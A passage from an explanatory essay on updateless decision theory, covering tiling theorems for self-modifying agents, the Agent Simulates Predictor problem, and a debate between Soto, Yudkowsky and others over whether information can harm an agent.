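| UDT 1.0 | As above, and the agent never fails to coordinate with itself | The agent does not strictly prefer any self-modifying act |
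| UDT 1.0 | Five narrower assumptions | The agent does not strictly prefer any self-modifying act |

The result for UDT 1.1 is easy to prove. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behavior without it, and the proof assumes that both yield the same utility. Some such assumption is necessary, because otherwise the environment could punish agents for staying as they are. But the proof involves hardly any trust, since a single calculation settles everything the agent will ever do. Demski and colleagues want theorems that cover agents that can't predict their own later choices.

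UDT 1.0 comes closer to this, but it may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a red or green button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it presses red too and gets only $5. Such an agent has a reason to rewrite itself. The simpler theorem for UDT 1.0 assumes this never happens. Demski and colleagues call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable" because it amounts to assuming that the agent thinks its own decisions are good.

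Their last theorem replaces it with these assumptions:

- Each self-modifying act changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and does not force any further self-modification.
- The act is worth as much as its harmless counterpart would be if the agent were going to make the forced choice anyway.
- If the agent leaves one of two related choices to its own procedure for finding the best pair, it expects to do at least as well as with the best pair it could name.
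- The agent is certain that the choice it would make for one observation is also part of the best pair.
- The agent is certain that it follows the UDT 1.0 rule, though it need not know what the rule will tell it to do.

The proof shows that the value of any self-modifying act is no higher than the value of the best pair of choices, which is no higher than what the agent expects if it leaves the later choice to its own procedure. Since the agent knows it will use that procedure anyway, it gains nothing by forcing the choice. The assumption about leaving a choice to the procedure is very strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

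In ASP, handing a single decision to a fixed one-boxer meets the limit on self-modification, because it changes only one later response. But if the predictor can recognise only simple programs, the payoff depends on more than the agent's outward behaviour, so the fairness assumptions fail.

A bigger problem is that the theorems don't cover agents that learn logical facts. They assume a fixed set of beliefs, so they don't model an agent that is unsure what a computation will output and later finds out. If the result of the parent's simulation were treated as an observation, the theorem for UDT 1.1 might apply. But the agent's fixed beliefs would then have to treat the prediction as uncertain even after the agent had computed it, and how to produce such beliefs is the unsolved part of the problem.

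Demski and colleagues acknowledge this gap and offer only conjectures about how to fill it. One obstacle, as in policy selection, is that a logical inductor's early beliefs are poor. Another is that it is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. They propose treating the agent's entire set of beliefs as the observation, but a statement listing all of the inductor's current prices would be far longer than any statement it has yet priced. Sam Eisenstat has proposed an extension called Bayesian logical induction that would assign probabilities to such long statements. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this, together with some further constraints on beliefs, would allow UDT 1.0 to work for agents that learn logical facts. Demski and Martín Soto had earlier developed a version of updateless theory for such agents, but it was not very good and did not lead to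 a tiling theorem.

### Whether information can do harm

In 2024, Soto argued that the difficulty is more than a gap in the theory, because an agent faces an unavoidable trade-off between the benefits of learning and the strategic benefits of ignoring what it learns. An agent that might face counterfactual mugging with the trillionth digit of π has a reason not to let its choices depend on that digit, but knowing the digit might also help it in situations it can't foresee. The agent could try to learn everything and then decide what to use. Soto replied that if this decision depends on what the agent has learned, it has already lost the strategic advantage, and otherwise it is just being updateless.

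Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose earlier work on decision theory prompted Dai to develop his own, objected that updateless agents need not fear information, because updatelessness protects them from being harmed by what they learn. In his view, learning means reacting to new information as one's past self would have wanted. He held that a rational agent should never need to stay ignorant unless someone else punishes it specifically for knowing something, and makes themselves worse off by doing so.

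Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes. He said his trade-off was about which facts the agent should let its actions depend on. The agent has to decide this using its early beliefs, and Soto thinks no rule for deciding works for all such beliefs.

Yudkowsky's answer seems right for ASP if the agent's early beliefs are good enough. The parent can simulate the predictor, see that the box is full, and still take only that box, so it gains nothing from a successor's ignorance. Soto's objection is about how the agent gets such beliefs, but he also allowed that the trade-off disappears if the agent knows in advance how a fact will be useful. An agent that expects to need the digit only for a television quiz can commit to calculating it for the quiz and then forgetting it. The parent in ASP likewise knows which fact to disregard, and usually has no other use for it. The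 trade-off is more serious in bargaining, where commitment races leave little time to work out which facts about a rival are safe to use.

Another participant in the discussion proposed that an agent should be updateless about its observations but update on everything it computes. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking. It would do badly in counterfactual mugging with a logical coin, but the participant thought this problem would be rare, and that the agent could deal with it by committing in advance, for example by making another agent, which would be a hand-over. This agent is unstable by design, and in ASP it too would have a reason to hand over the decision before it finished its simulation.

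Soto answered that the agent would have to commit before it had thought much about anything, so the commitment might be a bad one. He also doubted that there is a sharp line between observations and computations. Demski has a similar worry in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*. He writes that being updateless still seems worthwhile for empirical facts but doesn't seem to make sense for logical ones. He is uncomfortable treating them so differently, because he doesn't think they divide cleanly.

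Complete stability may also be too much to ask of an agent that keeps learning. Soto thinks an agent can have it only by choosing according to its present beliefs and keeping them forever. He thinks it more realistic for the early stage in policy selection to keep learning too, but much more slowly than the later stage. The agent might then keep its policy of paying in counterfactual mugging for a long time before changing its mind.

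*Open-minded updatelessness* considers agents that revise their starting beliefs when they think of new possibilities. In general, such an agent cannot both do what is best by its starting beliefs and be safe from exploitation. A weak successor that never revises its beliefs might be harder to exploit in this way, but it could not take account of anything its parent had not thought of.

A stable agent might also hand over decisions to cooperate with others. *Who's Afraid of Acausal Trades?* (2026), a general introduction to trade between parties that cannot interact, does not discuss ASP. But a commenter on it argued that updateless policy selection helps an agent coordinate with other instances of itself, not with strangers who have never considered it. To coordinate with strangers, agents could each start following a shared contract, which might itself be an agent with its own values. They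 would choose the contract according to their values, but usually without knowing what it would lead them to do. An agent that signed would give another program influence over its decisions to gain partners, not to guard against its own calculations. The commenter thought that starting to follow such a contract would probably break some of the properties that updatelessness requires, so it is unclear whether an agent could sign one and remain stable.
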